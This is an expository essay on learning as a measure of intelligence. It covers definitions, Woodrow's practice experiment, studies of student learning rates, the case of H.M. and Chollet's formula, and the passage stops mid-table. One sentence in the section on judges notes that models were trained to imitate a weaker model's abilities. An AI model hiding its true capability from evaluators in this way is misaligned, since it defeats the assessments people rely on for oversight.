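# Learning from experience as a test of intelligence, and how to assess AI that may exceed humans

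## What it means to judge intelligence by learning

Learning from experience means improving at a task, in a lasting or usable way, because of earlier contact with that task or related ones. Psychologists have long treated this ability as a mark of intelligence, and some have equated the two. Teachers, too, tend to call a child bright for picking up a new subject quickly, and are less impressed by one who knows the answers from drill.

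Researchers now apply the same thought to artificial intelligence (AI), where it fits less easily. The best-known AI systems of the 2020s are language models, programs that produce text and acquire most of their abilities during a long period of training. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the program that determine its output, and developers normally don't change them afterwards. A system may therefore have a great deal of skill (how well it performs a task at a given moment) but show little lasting improvement from use. Whether such a system counts as intelligent depends partly on how learning relates to intelligence. It also depends on who is judging, because machines already beat the best people at some tasks, and an examiner may be unable to follow a performance that exceeds their own ability.

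### Verbal definitions

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, many of which mention learning. The psychologist W. F. Dearborn defined intelligence as "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", and H. Woodrow defined it as "the capacity to acquire capacity". The AI researcher Marvin Minsky defined it as "the ability to solve hard problems", with no condition on how the solver came by that ability. A machine built with a method for every hard problem anyone can think of, but no means of acquiring new methods, would be highly intelligent by Minsky's definition but not intelligent at all by Woodrow's, because it could not add to the capacities it was given.

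Legg and Hutter's definition, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", does not mention learning either, but they regard it as implicit. They had argued in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) that an intelligent agent has to deal with situations nobody could wholly anticipate, so it may do badly at first and must be able to adapt. On this view learning is a means to success, which leaves room, at least in principle, for a system whose priors (what it brings to a task before any experience of it) are so rich that it seldom needs to learn.

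S. S. Colvin made an early case, in the 1921 symposium *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, that intelligence is equivalent to the capacity to learn. His definition excluded the instincts of ants and bees but included animals that learn only by trial and error. Colvin also pointed out that intelligence tests mostly do not measure learning directly. A vocabulary test records what a person has already learned, and the examiner infers the ability to learn from that. The inference holds only if everyone who takes the test has had a common opportunity to learn the material. Schoolchildren in one town may roughly meet that condition, but a person and a language model trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime plainly do not.

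### Turing's child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing brought learning into the discussion of machines at its start. Turing (1950) proposed the "imitation game", in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, and then discussed the objections he expected. One was that machines would never do certain things, such as "learn from experience". Another came from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed. She wrote that the engine had no pretension to originate anything and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

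Turing first answered Lovelace by agreeing with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had only described the machines she had evidence about, and had not shown that no machine could learn. He also said that machines often surprised him, because nobody immediately sees every consequence of the rules they set. He did not expect this second answer to satisfy a critic, who could always attribute the surprise to a creative act by the person surprised.

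Turing later suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it, because he estimated that programming a machine directly to play the imitation game would take about sixty people fifty years at his own pace of work. A simple child machine would become less likely to repeat whatever had come just before a punishment signal, and more likely to repeat what had come before a reward. Rewards and punishments carry little information, so the teacher would also need a language for giving orders. The experimenter would teach one such machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing had taught a few things to a child machine of his own, but he thought his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

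Turing wrote that someone who teaches a machine in this way will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". The programmer orders the machine to learn, and the basic rules of learning stay fixed, but under them the machine acquires lesser rules that come and go, much as laws change under a constitution. Lovelace's sentence is therefore still true in a limited sense, since fixed rules govern everything the machine does, but it no longer follows that anybody knows how to order the particular things it ends up doing. Turing did not claim to have settled whether this amounts to originating anything. The teacher's ignorance lets the machine go beyond its instructions, but it also makes the machine harder to examine.

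### Three claims about learning

People who say that intelligence is the ability to learn may mean one of three things: that nothing is intelligent unless it can learn, that anything that learns is intelligent to the extent that it learns, or that the faster of two learners is more intelligent. Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others.

The claim that intelligence requires learning is hardest to apply to a system that has learned a great deal and then stopped. Such a system meets Colvin's definition, because he counted an individual as intelligent in so far as he "has learned, or can learn" to adjust to his environment. Dearborn and Woodrow spoke only of a present capacity to learn, so a system that no longer learns would fail their definitions however much it knew. The dispute about language models with fixed weights is largely about whether past learning is enough.

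The claim that learning is sufficient for intelligence is harder to defend. Turing's reward-and-punishment machine learns, since its past experience improves what it does next, but few people would call a device intelligent for doing this with three levers and a bell. Colvin accepted the parallel conclusion that simple animals are intelligent if they learn. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to add a condition, and the natural one is range, the ability to improve at many different things.

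The remaining option is to measure degrees of intelligence by speed of learning. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) objects that many studies find children learn better than adults, so by this measure people would become less intelligent as they grow up. A defender could compare only learners of the same age, roughly as school tests do, but then the measure couldn't be used to compare a person with a machine. Chen also objects that some AI systems take in hundreds of thousands of data points in a short time, and would score far above people. The problem here seems to be the unit, since a system that needs a million examples and processes them in an hour learns quickly if speed is measured by time, but slowly if it is measured by the number of examples needed.

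Even with the unit settled, "faster" can be ambiguous. Suppose Anna and Ben practise the same kind of puzzle and take a test marked out of 100.

| Hours of practice | Anna's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | 75 | 25 |
| 10 | 80 | 70 |

After ten hours Anna has more skill, with a score of 80 to Ben's 70, but Ben has the higher gain score (final score minus initial score), 50 to Anna's 20. Anna learns faster over the first two hours, gaining 7.5 points an hour to Ben's 2.5. Ben learns faster over the next eight, gaining more than 5.5 points an hour to Anna's 0.6 or so. If both continued at their later rates, Ben would catch up after two more hours. Chen describes a similar pair of students and concludes that most learning has no definite end at which to compare learners.

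Legg and Hutter illustrate the same problem in their 2006 paper with two simple programs. Each program repeatedly chooses 0 or 1 and receives a reward equal to its choice. The first always chooses at random. The second chooses 0 for the first 100 rounds, 1 until round 5,000, and at random after that. The first program does better early on, the second does better in the middle, and in the long run they do equally well. Legg and Hutter conclude that which program is better depends on how much one cares about early and late rewards, so their formal measure has to include that preference. The example also shows that a rising score isn't always evidence of learning. The second program improves sharply at round 101, but it has learned nothing, because its rule set the change in advance and the rewards it received had no influence on it.

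Identical scores can mislead too. The 1915 article *On the Relation of Intelligence to Efficiency* describes two people who add columns of figures equally well at first and equally well after the same number of repetitions. One had the best instruction available and the other worked it out alone. The author saw some reason to judge the untaught person more competent, because the other's progress partly reflected what the teacher knew. So a fair comparison needs to specify the learner's starting point, the amount of practice, the help given and when to stop measuring. Most published comparisons of people and machines give only a final score.

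### The three roles of humans in assessing AI

When researchers describe a system as above or below "human level", they compare its result with a human baseline, which is the result of a chosen group of people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks under the same conditions as the machine. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, would rather use the whole world's population. The choice can affect whether a system counts as above human level. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they report that experts in the field average about 70 percent and that leading models had reached 85 to 88 percent. A random sample of adults would presumably score far lower, so a much weaker model could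 have exceeded that baseline.

Romero and colleagues propose a better scale that still uses people as the reference. They grade each question by the share *p* of the world's population that would answer it correctly, and set its level at *L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*), where *B* is a fixed base. With a base of 10, one person in a hundred can answer a level 2 question, and one in a hundred thousand can answer a level 5 question. One weakness is that they have human data only from particular samples and use a language model to estimate the rest. Another is that the scale has an upper limit. There are about eight billion people, so with a base of 10 the highest possible level is just under 10, and if nobody can do a task, *p* is zero and the formula gives no level. A human reference can therefore show that a system has exceeded the human range, but not by how much.

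Tests often also treat human performance as the top of the scale. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares human and machine results on several benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). For two of them, office work by software agents and household chores by robots, it sets the human baseline at 100 percent because the designers chose tasks that people routinely perform. This is reasonable while machines score lower, but once they reach 100 percent, the test cannot measure further improvement. Test makers then introduce harder questions, and Romero and colleagues point out that the old human baseline is of little use for the new test.

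People still measure AI against humans even when they try to define superhuman intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models are generally intelligent. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they distinguish ordinary conversation, expert performance and a "superhuman" tier, and hold that the leading models have reached expert performance. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, but a few people achieve these, so it is still the upper end of the human range. In the stricter sense, a superhuman system is better than the best people at a stated task, though it may be worse than a ten-year-old at another.

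The role of judge is the hardest to replace. Where there is no answer key, somebody has to read the answers and decide which are good. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) develops the principle that a judge can establish that two things differ but never that they are the same. An examiner who sees no difference between two proofs may be missing one that is too fine for that examiner to notice, so two systems that look equally good may differ greatly. Tests in general are one-sided in this way, because a success shows that a system can do something but a failure does not show that it cannot. The paper cites researchers who trained models to imitate a weaker model's abilities quite consistently. It also cites findings that the same answers can get different scores from different judges, and that a judge gives higher marks to a candidate whose mistakes resemble its own. Judges who notice different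 things may together do better than one good judge. Experiments are needed to find out how well a judge who could not have produced the answers can assess a stronger system.

### Anthropocentric bias

Human judges can also go wrong by expecting a machine to succeed and fail as people do. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish performance, how closely behaviour meets a standard of success, from competence, the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent because of panic. They complain that researchers studying language models worry about good performance without competence but overlook the possibility that a model that performs badly is competent.

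They call it "auxiliary oversight" to treat every failure as proof that an ability is missing, when something incidental may have caused it. In one of their examples, researchers found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to subjects across deeply nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no such preparation. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, gave the models a prompt with a few examples, they did as well as people or better. The original comparison lacked Colvin's common opportunity to learn, and here the models were the ones at a disadvantage.

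A determined advocate could excuse any failure this way. One dispute concerns letter puzzles in which ABC becomes ABE and the solver must change MNO in the same manner. Models matched average human performance on these but did worse when the experimenters scrambled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a programming tool. Millière and Rathkopf note that people have to keep track of positions too, but can look back at the alphabet. This excuse, at least, can be tested by giving the models a way to count. If they still fail, counting was not the obstacle.

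The other error, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to assume that a machine lacks real competence if it succeeds by a process unlike the human one. Millière and Rathkopf use addition as their example. A program with a general procedure for adding is competent, even if no person has ever added that way. A program that looks up sums in an enormous memorised table is not, because it can't answer a sum that is missing from the table.

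Human thinking is the only undisputed example of thinking in language, and the models learned from human writing, so one might argue that the human way must be the standard. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for, not as a condition of having the ability. If an ability is defined partly by how a brain implements it, no machine can have it, and no experiment could bear on the question. This reply is convincing for addition, where anyone can check any sum. It is less convincing for an ability like good judgement, because people disagree about what counts as a correct answer in a new case and rely partly on resemblance to human thinking to decide.

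Anthropomorphism is the opposite mistake, reading human traits into machines on thin evidence. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that trying to avoid it leads researchers to make the anthropocentric mistakes. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) found that anthropomorphic language is widespread and growing in research on language models. They include among its hidden assumptions the idea that models should take tests written for people. Such a test can overstate a model's abilities, because the model may earn a high score without the abilities a person would need, or understate them, because the format may be easy only for people.

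## Do more intelligent people learn faster? Practice experiments and a case of amnesia

The idea that intelligence is the ability to learn is easiest to check on people, because psychologists designed intelligence tests for them. If faster learners are more intelligent, people with high test scores should improve more than others when everyone practises the same task for the same time. Psychologists have looked for this difference since at least the 1920s. Stake (1961), in *Learning Parameters, Aptitudes, and Achievements*, found little evidence that people with high scores outperform the rest when an experimenter controls the conditions of learning.

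### Woodrow's practice experiment

In *The Relation Between Abilities and Improvement with Practice* (1938), Herbert Woodrow described an experiment in which 56 people practised seven tasks for 39 days. They added rows of long numbers, wrote digits under letters according to a key that changed daily, and reproduced patterns of spots after seeing them for fifteen seconds. They also made words from jumbled letters, crossed out vowels according to rules about the neighbouring letters, estimated where a pointer divided a metre rod, and drew small "gates" of five lines as fast as they could. Except when drawing gates, they never worked on the same sheet or list two days running. Before or after the practice, they took two standard intelligence tests, the Otis and the Thorndike CAVD, and several shorter tests such as verbal analogies.

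Practice raised the average score from about 47 to 86 correct digits in adding, from about 280 to 576 in crossing out vowels, and from 34 to 51 in making words.

Woodrow then ran a factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many scores by a few underlying factors, on 33 scores, including the initial, final and gain score for every task. In an analysis like his, a score's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor, and runs from −1 to 1. The Otis test had a loading of .832 on the first factor, and the analogies tests had similar loadings. Woodrow thought this factor somewhat resembled *g*, the general intelligence proposed by the psychologist Charles Spearman. With only 56 subjects, chance alone produces small loadings, so he regarded any under .26 as probably insignificant.

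| Task | Initial score | Final score | Gain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | .132 | .042 | −.042 |
| Digits for letters | .032 | −.209 | −.208 |
| Spot patterns | .368 | .120 | −.154 |
| Crossing out vowels | −.012 | .090 | .349 |
| Estimating length | .158 | .003 | −.166 |
| Drawing gates | .268 | .229 | −.043 |
| Making words | .126 | .150 | .009 |

*Loadings on the first factor in Woodrow's analysis.*

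Of the seven correlations between gains and intelligence test scores, only the one for crossing out vowels passes the threshold. Four of the others are negative, though only slightly except for digits. In general, people who did well on the intelligence tests did not gain more from practice. Woodrow also found no sign of a factor common to all the gains, so someone who improved a lot at adding was not more likely to improve a lot at estimating lengths.

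Woodrow's explanation is that an ability that matters equally before and after practice raises both the initial and the final score, so it cancels out of the gain. An ability contributes to the gain only if it matters more after practice than before. Woodrow found several abilities of this kind. A factor that seemed to be numerical had a loading of .239 on initial adding scores, .727 on final scores and .752 on the gain. By contrast, a factor in making words had a loading of .945 on initial scores, .744 on final scores and only −.066 on the gain. Practice changed what the tasks required, apparently because people began doing them differently, but it did not make the tasks depend more on intelligence.

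This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the initial and final scores in the table mostly have low loadings too, and only two of the fourteen exceed .26. Tasks that require so little intelligence at any stage are unlikely to reveal the advantages of being intelligent. Woodrow's experiment therefore weakens the claim that the faster learner is the more intelligent where the work is simple and repetitive, but it provides little evidence about learning algebra or a foreign language. It also weakens the claim that anything that learns is intelligent to the extent that it learns, because people who improve at one task and not at another have no single extent of learning to equate with intelligence. The experiment cannot settle whether intelligence requires learning, because everyone in it could learn.

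Someone who defines intelligence as the ability to learn could argue, without contradiction, that Woodrow's results discredit the intelligence tests. But the tests correlate substantially with school marks, as Stake notes, and schoolwork presumably involves learning. To make the argument, they would also need another measure of general learning ability, which Woodrow's gain scores do not provide.

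### Why gain scores mislead

Woodrow warned that his conclusions about gains depended on raw scores, such as the number of words completed. A rise from 90 to 95 may represent a much greater increase in ability than a rise from 40 to 45, or a smaller one. He had little doubt that converting the scores into equal steps of ability would considerably change his findings about gains. The choice of unit can even change which of two pupils appears to have gained more. A pupil who goes from 50 to 60 percent correct gains ten points and eliminates a fifth of her errors, while one who goes from 90 to 97 percent gains seven points and eliminates seven tenths of his.

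Ceilings also distort gains. Someone who starts with 95 out of 100 can gain at most five points, however quickly they learn. Able people tend to start with high scores, so a test with a low ceiling makes them look like slow learners. Woodrow mostly avoided this problem. For example, his sheets had 120 sets of jumbled letters, and the average subject was solving only 51 of them at the end.

The remaining difficulty is noise. Luck on the first day raises a person's initial score and reduces their measured gain, which again makes high starters appear to learn slowly. Noise in the final score adds to the uncertainty. Suppose that both scores have reliability *r* (roughly, the correlation between two sittings of the same test), the same spread, and a correlation of *c* with each other. The reliability of the gain is then (*r* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). If *r* is 0.80 and *c* is 0.70, the gain has a reliability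 of only 0.33, so most of the difference between one person's gain and another's is chance. Woodrow averaged scores over several days at the start and end of practice and reached an average reliability of 0.94. With the same *c*, the gains would have a reliability of 0.80. Noise is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for his result, although Stake called the gain score in general "a crude and biased measure of improvability".

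One alternative is to fit a curve to each person's whole record and use its slope as the measure of learning speed. Woodrow did this in 1946 with S-shaped curves, and according to Stake the slopes were not closely related to intelligence either. But the same people's slopes on two parallel tasks correlated at only .36, and a measure that unreliable is unlikely to correlate strongly with anything else.

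### Learning rates in school courses

Teaching software now records every answer a student gives, so researchers can fit learning curves to far more data than Woodrow could have collected. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, analysed 1.3 million answers from 6,946 students, who ranged from late elementary school to college. The answers came from 27 datasets from courses in mathematics, science and languages. The researchers divided each course into small skills, such as doing the multiplication first in 30 − 2 × 8, and counted every task that used a skill as one opportunity to learn it.

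To get round the problem of unequal steps they worked in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of a correct answer. A probability of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, and 80 percent has 1.39. On this scale the pupil who went from 50 to 60 percent gained 0.41, and the one who went from 90 to 97 percent gained 1.28. The model for student *i* and skill *k* is a straight line:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = (*θ* + *θ<sub>i</sub>* + *β<sub>k</sub>*) + (*δ* + *δ<sub>i</sub>* + *γ<sub>k</sub>*) × *T*

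Here *T* is the number of times the student has already had a chance to practise the skill. The first bracket is the starting level, made up of an overall average, an adjustment for the student and an adjustment for the skill. The second bracket is the learning rate, made up of the same three kinds of parts. The dispute is about *θ<sub>i</sub>*, which is how far a student's starting level differs from the average, and *δ<sub>i</sub>*, which is how far the student's learning rate does.

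Students typically began at about 65 percent correct and gained about 0.1 log-odds, or 2.5 percentage points, with each practice opportunity. Starting levels varied widely, from about 55 percent for the lower half to 75 percent for the upper half, but learning rates hardly varied. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) compares how much practice students need to reach 80 percent. A student at the 25th percentile for starting level needs about 13 opportunities, and one at the 75th percentile needs 4. When students are ranked by learning rate instead, those at the same percentiles need 8 and 7.

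Koedinger and colleagues found that learning rates varied between students, but only slightly. A model that gave each student a separate rate fitted better than one with a common rate in 21 of the 27 datasets by one statistical criterion, and in 15 by another. The researchers stress that the software provided favourable conditions, including immediate feedback, explanations on demand and repeated practice, and suggest that gaps in achievement come from differences in opportunity. In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, Koedinger promises students who start behind that they will make "just as much progress as anyone else" if they persist.

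Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* (2024), repeated the analysis on more than 15,000 students working on six topics in school mathematics. Learning rates varied most in a topic on quadrilaterals, where the average was 0.45 log-odds per opportunity and the quartiles were near 0.39 and 0.51. The three researchers work for Carnegie Learning, which makes the software, but their result agrees with a study of general chemistry, *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* (2025), in which students at the quartiles began at 54 and 69 percent and had nearly parallel learning curves.

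These records contain no intelligence scores, so they are only indirect evidence about intelligence. If students learn at almost the same rate but differ considerably in intelligence, speed of learning cannot be what makes one student more intelligent than another. This would weaken the claim about faster learners more than Woodrow's experiment does, because the material is ordinary schoolwork. It would not affect the other two claims.

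*Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* (2025) reached a similar result in the laboratory, without relying on records of coursework. It studied the gradual, unconscious learning of sequences of movements. In four experiments everyone learned, but when the researchers measured the rate repeatedly, nobody was consistently faster than the others. The same procedure did reveal stable differences in processing speed and working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it), so it could detect differences where they existed, though the sample may have missed rare cases of unusual talent. The finding also counts against the claim that anything that learns is intelligent in proportion to how much it learns, since judged by this kind of learning, everyone would be about equally intelligent.

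### Disputes over the learning-rate findings

In *Critique of Paper*, the mathematics teacher Justin Skycak objects to calling the learning rates in Koedinger's study similar. He calculates that students at the upper quartile learn about twice as fast in log-odds as those at the lower quartile, and adds that even the upper quartile is far below the students who become mathematicians. The median figures that Lee and colleagues quote give a smaller ratio of about 1.2, with the quartiles 0.018 apart around an average of 0.09, at roughly 0.08 and 0.10.

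Lee and colleagues nevertheless give a reason to distrust that small gap. The model fits a straight line to each student, but learning curves usually flatten with practice, so the slope depends on how much practice the line covers. Students' attempts at a skill ranged from a handful to hundreds. This variation isn't random, because many programs let students move on once they have mastered a skill, which leaves fast learners with short records.

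To test how much this matters, Lee and colleagues refitted the same model using only the first ten attempts at each skill. The estimated spread of starting levels barely changed, but the spread of learning rates grew in 18 of the 20 datasets they could use, with a median increase of 118 percent. They also separated records of ten attempts or fewer from longer ones in nine datasets, and in all nine the shorter records gave a wider spread of rates. In one of these, a high-school geometry course with 51 students, the upper quartile learned about 1.3 times as fast as the lower according to the long records, but about twice as fast according to the short ones, if rates follow the bell curve the model assumes. But in one of the courses on fractions, the ratio was below 1.2 even in the short records.

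So Skycak's twofold difference is plausible for some courses, though Lee and colleagues do not claim that the shorter records give the true rates. They regard the size of the differences as an open question. The larger replication by Simpson and colleagues does not settle it, because it used the same model on the same kind of record. Simpson and colleagues expected to find more variation in lessons that give every student the same number of opportunities.

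Skycak's other objection would hold even if all the slopes were identical. The students had usually heard a lecture or read a text before their first recorded answer, and the model counts what they learned from it as part of their starting level. He illustrates this with two students based on the quartiles in Koedinger's study. Student A begins at 75 percent and reaches 80 percent after three or four questions, while student B begins at 55 percent and needs 13.

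- A's log-odds rise from 1.10 to 1.39, a gain of 0.29. Over 3.5 questions this is about 0.08 per question.
- B's log-odds rise from 0.20 to 1.39, a gain of 1.19. Over 13 questions this is about 0.09 per question.

By this measure B learns slightly faster. But suppose both had scored 50 percent, which is 0 in log-odds, on a test before the lesson. If the lesson counts as one more opportunity, A gained 1.39 in 4.5 opportunities, or 0.31 for each, and B gained the same amount in 14, or 0.10 for each, so A learned three times as fast. Suppose instead that A was already at 75 percent before the lesson, perhaps because of an earlier course. Then A learned nothing from the lesson, and Koedinger's interpretation is right. The recorded answers are the same in both cases, so only a test before the lesson could tell us which is true. The AI researcher François Chollet's formal measure of intelligence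 corrects for priors to deal with this kind of confusion.

Skycak supports his interpretation with the case of a boy he taught for an hour each weekend. The boy solved about 400 problems in a year and got the top mark in an advanced calculus examination, while five pupils in Skycak's accelerated class solved about 4,000 each and averaged 3.6 out of 5. But the boy had already spent three years discussing mathematics with Skycak, and Skycak chose his most gifted pupil as the example, not a random one. The case shows at most that very fast learners exist, and they may be too rare to affect an average.

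Skycak also suggests how both sides could be partly right. Good teaching software divides a subject into small steps and gives plenty of review. A quick student can't get through a step faster than the software presents it, just as a fast reader has to read slowly if the words appear one at a time. Learning rates may look alike because the lessons are easy enough for everybody, and differences could appear when the steps get larger. So he doubts Koedinger's suggestion that anyone with good conditions and enough practice will master advanced calculus.

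### Learning that requires finding a rule

There is some evidence that intelligence helps more when the material is complex. In the studies Stake reviewed, correlations between learning and either intelligence scores or course marks ranged from around zero to about .5. They were usually higher for "rational" learning, where a person can work out what to do, than for rote learning. A correlation of .5 is substantial in psychology, but it leaves three quarters of the variation among learners unexplained.

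Later experiments suggest the same. Skycak cites McDaniel and colleagues (2014), who had people learn from examples how one quantity depended on another. Those with greater working-memory capacity learned faster. They were also more likely to find the underlying rule, while others memorised particular examples. The people who found rules were better at applying a newly learned category to cases they hadn't seen. Working memory is not the same as intelligence, but people with a large capacity also tend to do well on reasoning tests.

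The reason is probably that finding a rule takes reasoning. Someone who sees the rule after three examples doesn't need the other twenty, whereas reasoning doesn't make a person's handwriting faster. This would explain much of the disagreement among the studies. Woodrow's subjects repeated simple operations, and the subjects of the implicit-learning experiments had no rule to discover by conscious thought. Koedinger's students did have rules to learn, but the software explained them. Faster learning may therefore be a sign of greater intelligence when learners have to find the method themselves and start with similar knowledge. Even then, more intelligent people may learn faster because they already reason better, not because they have a separate ability to learn.

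### The patient H.M.

Studying a person who had lost most of the ability to learn would test more directly whether intelligence requires it. Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. during his lifetime, came close. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both of Molaison's temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. The operation reduced his seizures but left him almost unable to form new conscious memories.

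Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described him in *Loss of Recent Memory after Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957). In April 1955 he gave the date as March 1953. He did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without improving, and read the same magazines repeatedly without finding them familiar. He scored 67 on a standard memory scale, where the average is 100, and repetition did not help him learn difficult pairs of words. But his IQ was 112, up from 104 before the operation.

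If intelligence is a present capacity to learn, as Dearborn and Woodrow defined it, H.M. lost much of his intelligence in one operation, though his IQ did not decline. His case is evidence against the claim that nothing is intelligent unless it can still learn, at least if learning means forming lasting conscious memories. It is also evidence against ranking people's intelligence by how fast they learn, because H.M. learned facts more slowly than almost anyone yet scored above average for intelligence. One patient is enough to cast doubt on a universal claim, provided the tests measured what they were supposed to.

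One defence of the claim is that an IQ test draws heavily on earlier learning, and otherwise consists of problems that a person can solve within a few minutes. H.M. had learned normally for most of his first 27 years, and could hold information in mind for as long as he kept attending to it, so an intelligence test given in one sitting could not show that he would remember nothing of it later. The other defence is that he still satisfies Colvin's definition, for which past learning is enough.

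The other defence is that H.M. had not lost every kind of learning. Milner reported in 1962 that she had asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand and the paper only in a mirror, which nearly everyone finds awkward at first. He made fewer errors with practice over three days and kept his improvement overnight, although he did not remember having done the task before. The part of the brain that Scoville removed is evidently necessary for remembering new facts and events, but not for acquiring this sort of skill. Anyone who says that intelligence requires learning therefore has to specify which kind, and it is unlikely to be the kind involved in mirror drawing.

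## A formula for learning efficiency, and its rivals

Practice experiments compare people who may have started with different knowledge, and mostly test them on the kind of problem they practised. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) proposed a formula that accounts for both limitations. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how far it has to generalize beyond what it practised.

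### How developers buy skill

Chollet begins by arguing that skill is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. In the 1970s the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell expected chess to require planning, memory and several kinds of learning, because people use these when they play. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through possible moves, an ability that was useful only for similar board games. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have acquired the skill with abilities that would help elsewhere. This inference fails for a program, because its developers may have supplied the skill directly.

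A developer can give a program this kind of skill in two ways. One is to write the knowledge in, as when an engineer solves an IQ-test puzzle and turns the method into a program. The program will solve that puzzle every time, but only the engineer has shown any intelligence. The other is to supply a lot of data. Imagine a program that stores millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and responds to a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations it could master any game, yet it would still fail if somebody changed the rules. The program learns, since every situation added improves its play, so it is a counterexample to the claim that anything that learns is intelligent to the extent that it learns.

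Some AI researchers complain that critics stop calling a task a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. Chollet agrees with the critics that the programs aren't intelligent, because a chess program is a product of its designers' intelligence. He thinks no single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range. A sceptic could use this position to avoid ever crediting a machine with intelligence, so Chollet needs to specify a measure on which a machine could do well.

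### The terms of the formula

Chollet separates the learner from what it produces. An "intelligent system" practises a task, receives feedback and produces a "skill program", a fixed procedure for that task. The skill program then handles new situations without further help from the system, and Chollet defines its skill as its average score. In one of his examples, the intelligent system is an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games, and the skill program is the finished network for one game.

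The system's intelligence, *I*, is the average over all tasks in the scope of

*ω* × *θ* × Σ<sub>*C*</sub> [*p<sub>C</sub>* × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)]

- The *scope* is the set of tasks that the evaluator cares about and the system can learn.
- *θ* is the pass mark for a task, the level of skill at which the evaluator regards it as solved, and *ω* is the value the evaluator places on solving it. Choosing *ω* well also makes scores on different tasks comparable.
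- *C* is a curriculum, one possible course of practice, and *p<sub>C</sub>* is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system up to the pass mark, so a system that succeeds half the time loses about half the credit.
- *GD* is generalization difficulty, or how much a solution requires beyond what the practice and the system's own priors provide.
- *P* stands for priors and *E* for experience.

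Another version of the formula replaces the pass mark with the highest skill the system can reach.

Chollet needs a common unit to add priors to experience, and he takes it from algorithmic information theory, a branch of computer science from the 1960s. The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols, *H*(*s*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a low complexity because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list can print them. The relative complexity *H*(*s* | *t*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *s* when given *t* as input. If *t* contains most of *s*, the relative complexity is small.

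A program is also a string, so the same theory can measure how much one program contributes to another. Let *S* be the shortest program that reaches the pass mark in new situations, *M*<sub>0</sub> the learner before practice, and *R* the shortest program that does perfectly in the practice situations. Then

*P* = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *M*<sub>0</sub>)] / *H*(*S*)

*GD* = *H*(*S* | *R*, *M*<sub>0</sub>) / *H*(*S*)

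Priors are therefore the share of the solution that the learner has before it starts. The value runs from 0, when the learner knows nothing useful, to 1, when it effectively has the whole solution. Knowledge that is irrelevant to the task hardly affects the value.

Experience is a sum over the steps of practice. If *M<sub>t</sub>* is the learner at step *t* and *d<sub>t</sub>* is the information it receives there, then

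*E* = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> [*H*(*S* | *M<sub>t</sub>*) − *H*(*S* | *M<sub>t</sub>*, *d<sub>t</sub>*)] / *H*(*S*)

Each step adds to a learner's experience only the information that is relevant to the task and new to that learner. Suppose a fast learner absorbs everything useful in the first ten steps of a hundred-step course, while a slow one needs all hundred. The last ninety steps add to the slow learner's experience but not to the fast learner's.

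Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero". If the next point is −0.1 and is labeled "true", the rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that being ready for new situations can require information that the old ones did not. One could equally well choose a third point that the short rule gets right, and the task would then have no generalization difficulty.

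### A more skilled system that is less intelligent

The numbers in this example are invented. Two systems learn an unfamiliar card game. To pass, a system must win 80 percent of its games, and the shortest program that does so is 1,000 bits long. The value *ω* is 1.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Games won after all its practice | 95% | 82% |
| Bits of the solution missing at the start | 200 | 900 |
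| Priors, *P* | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Experience needed to reach the pass mark, *E* | 0.4 | 0.9 |
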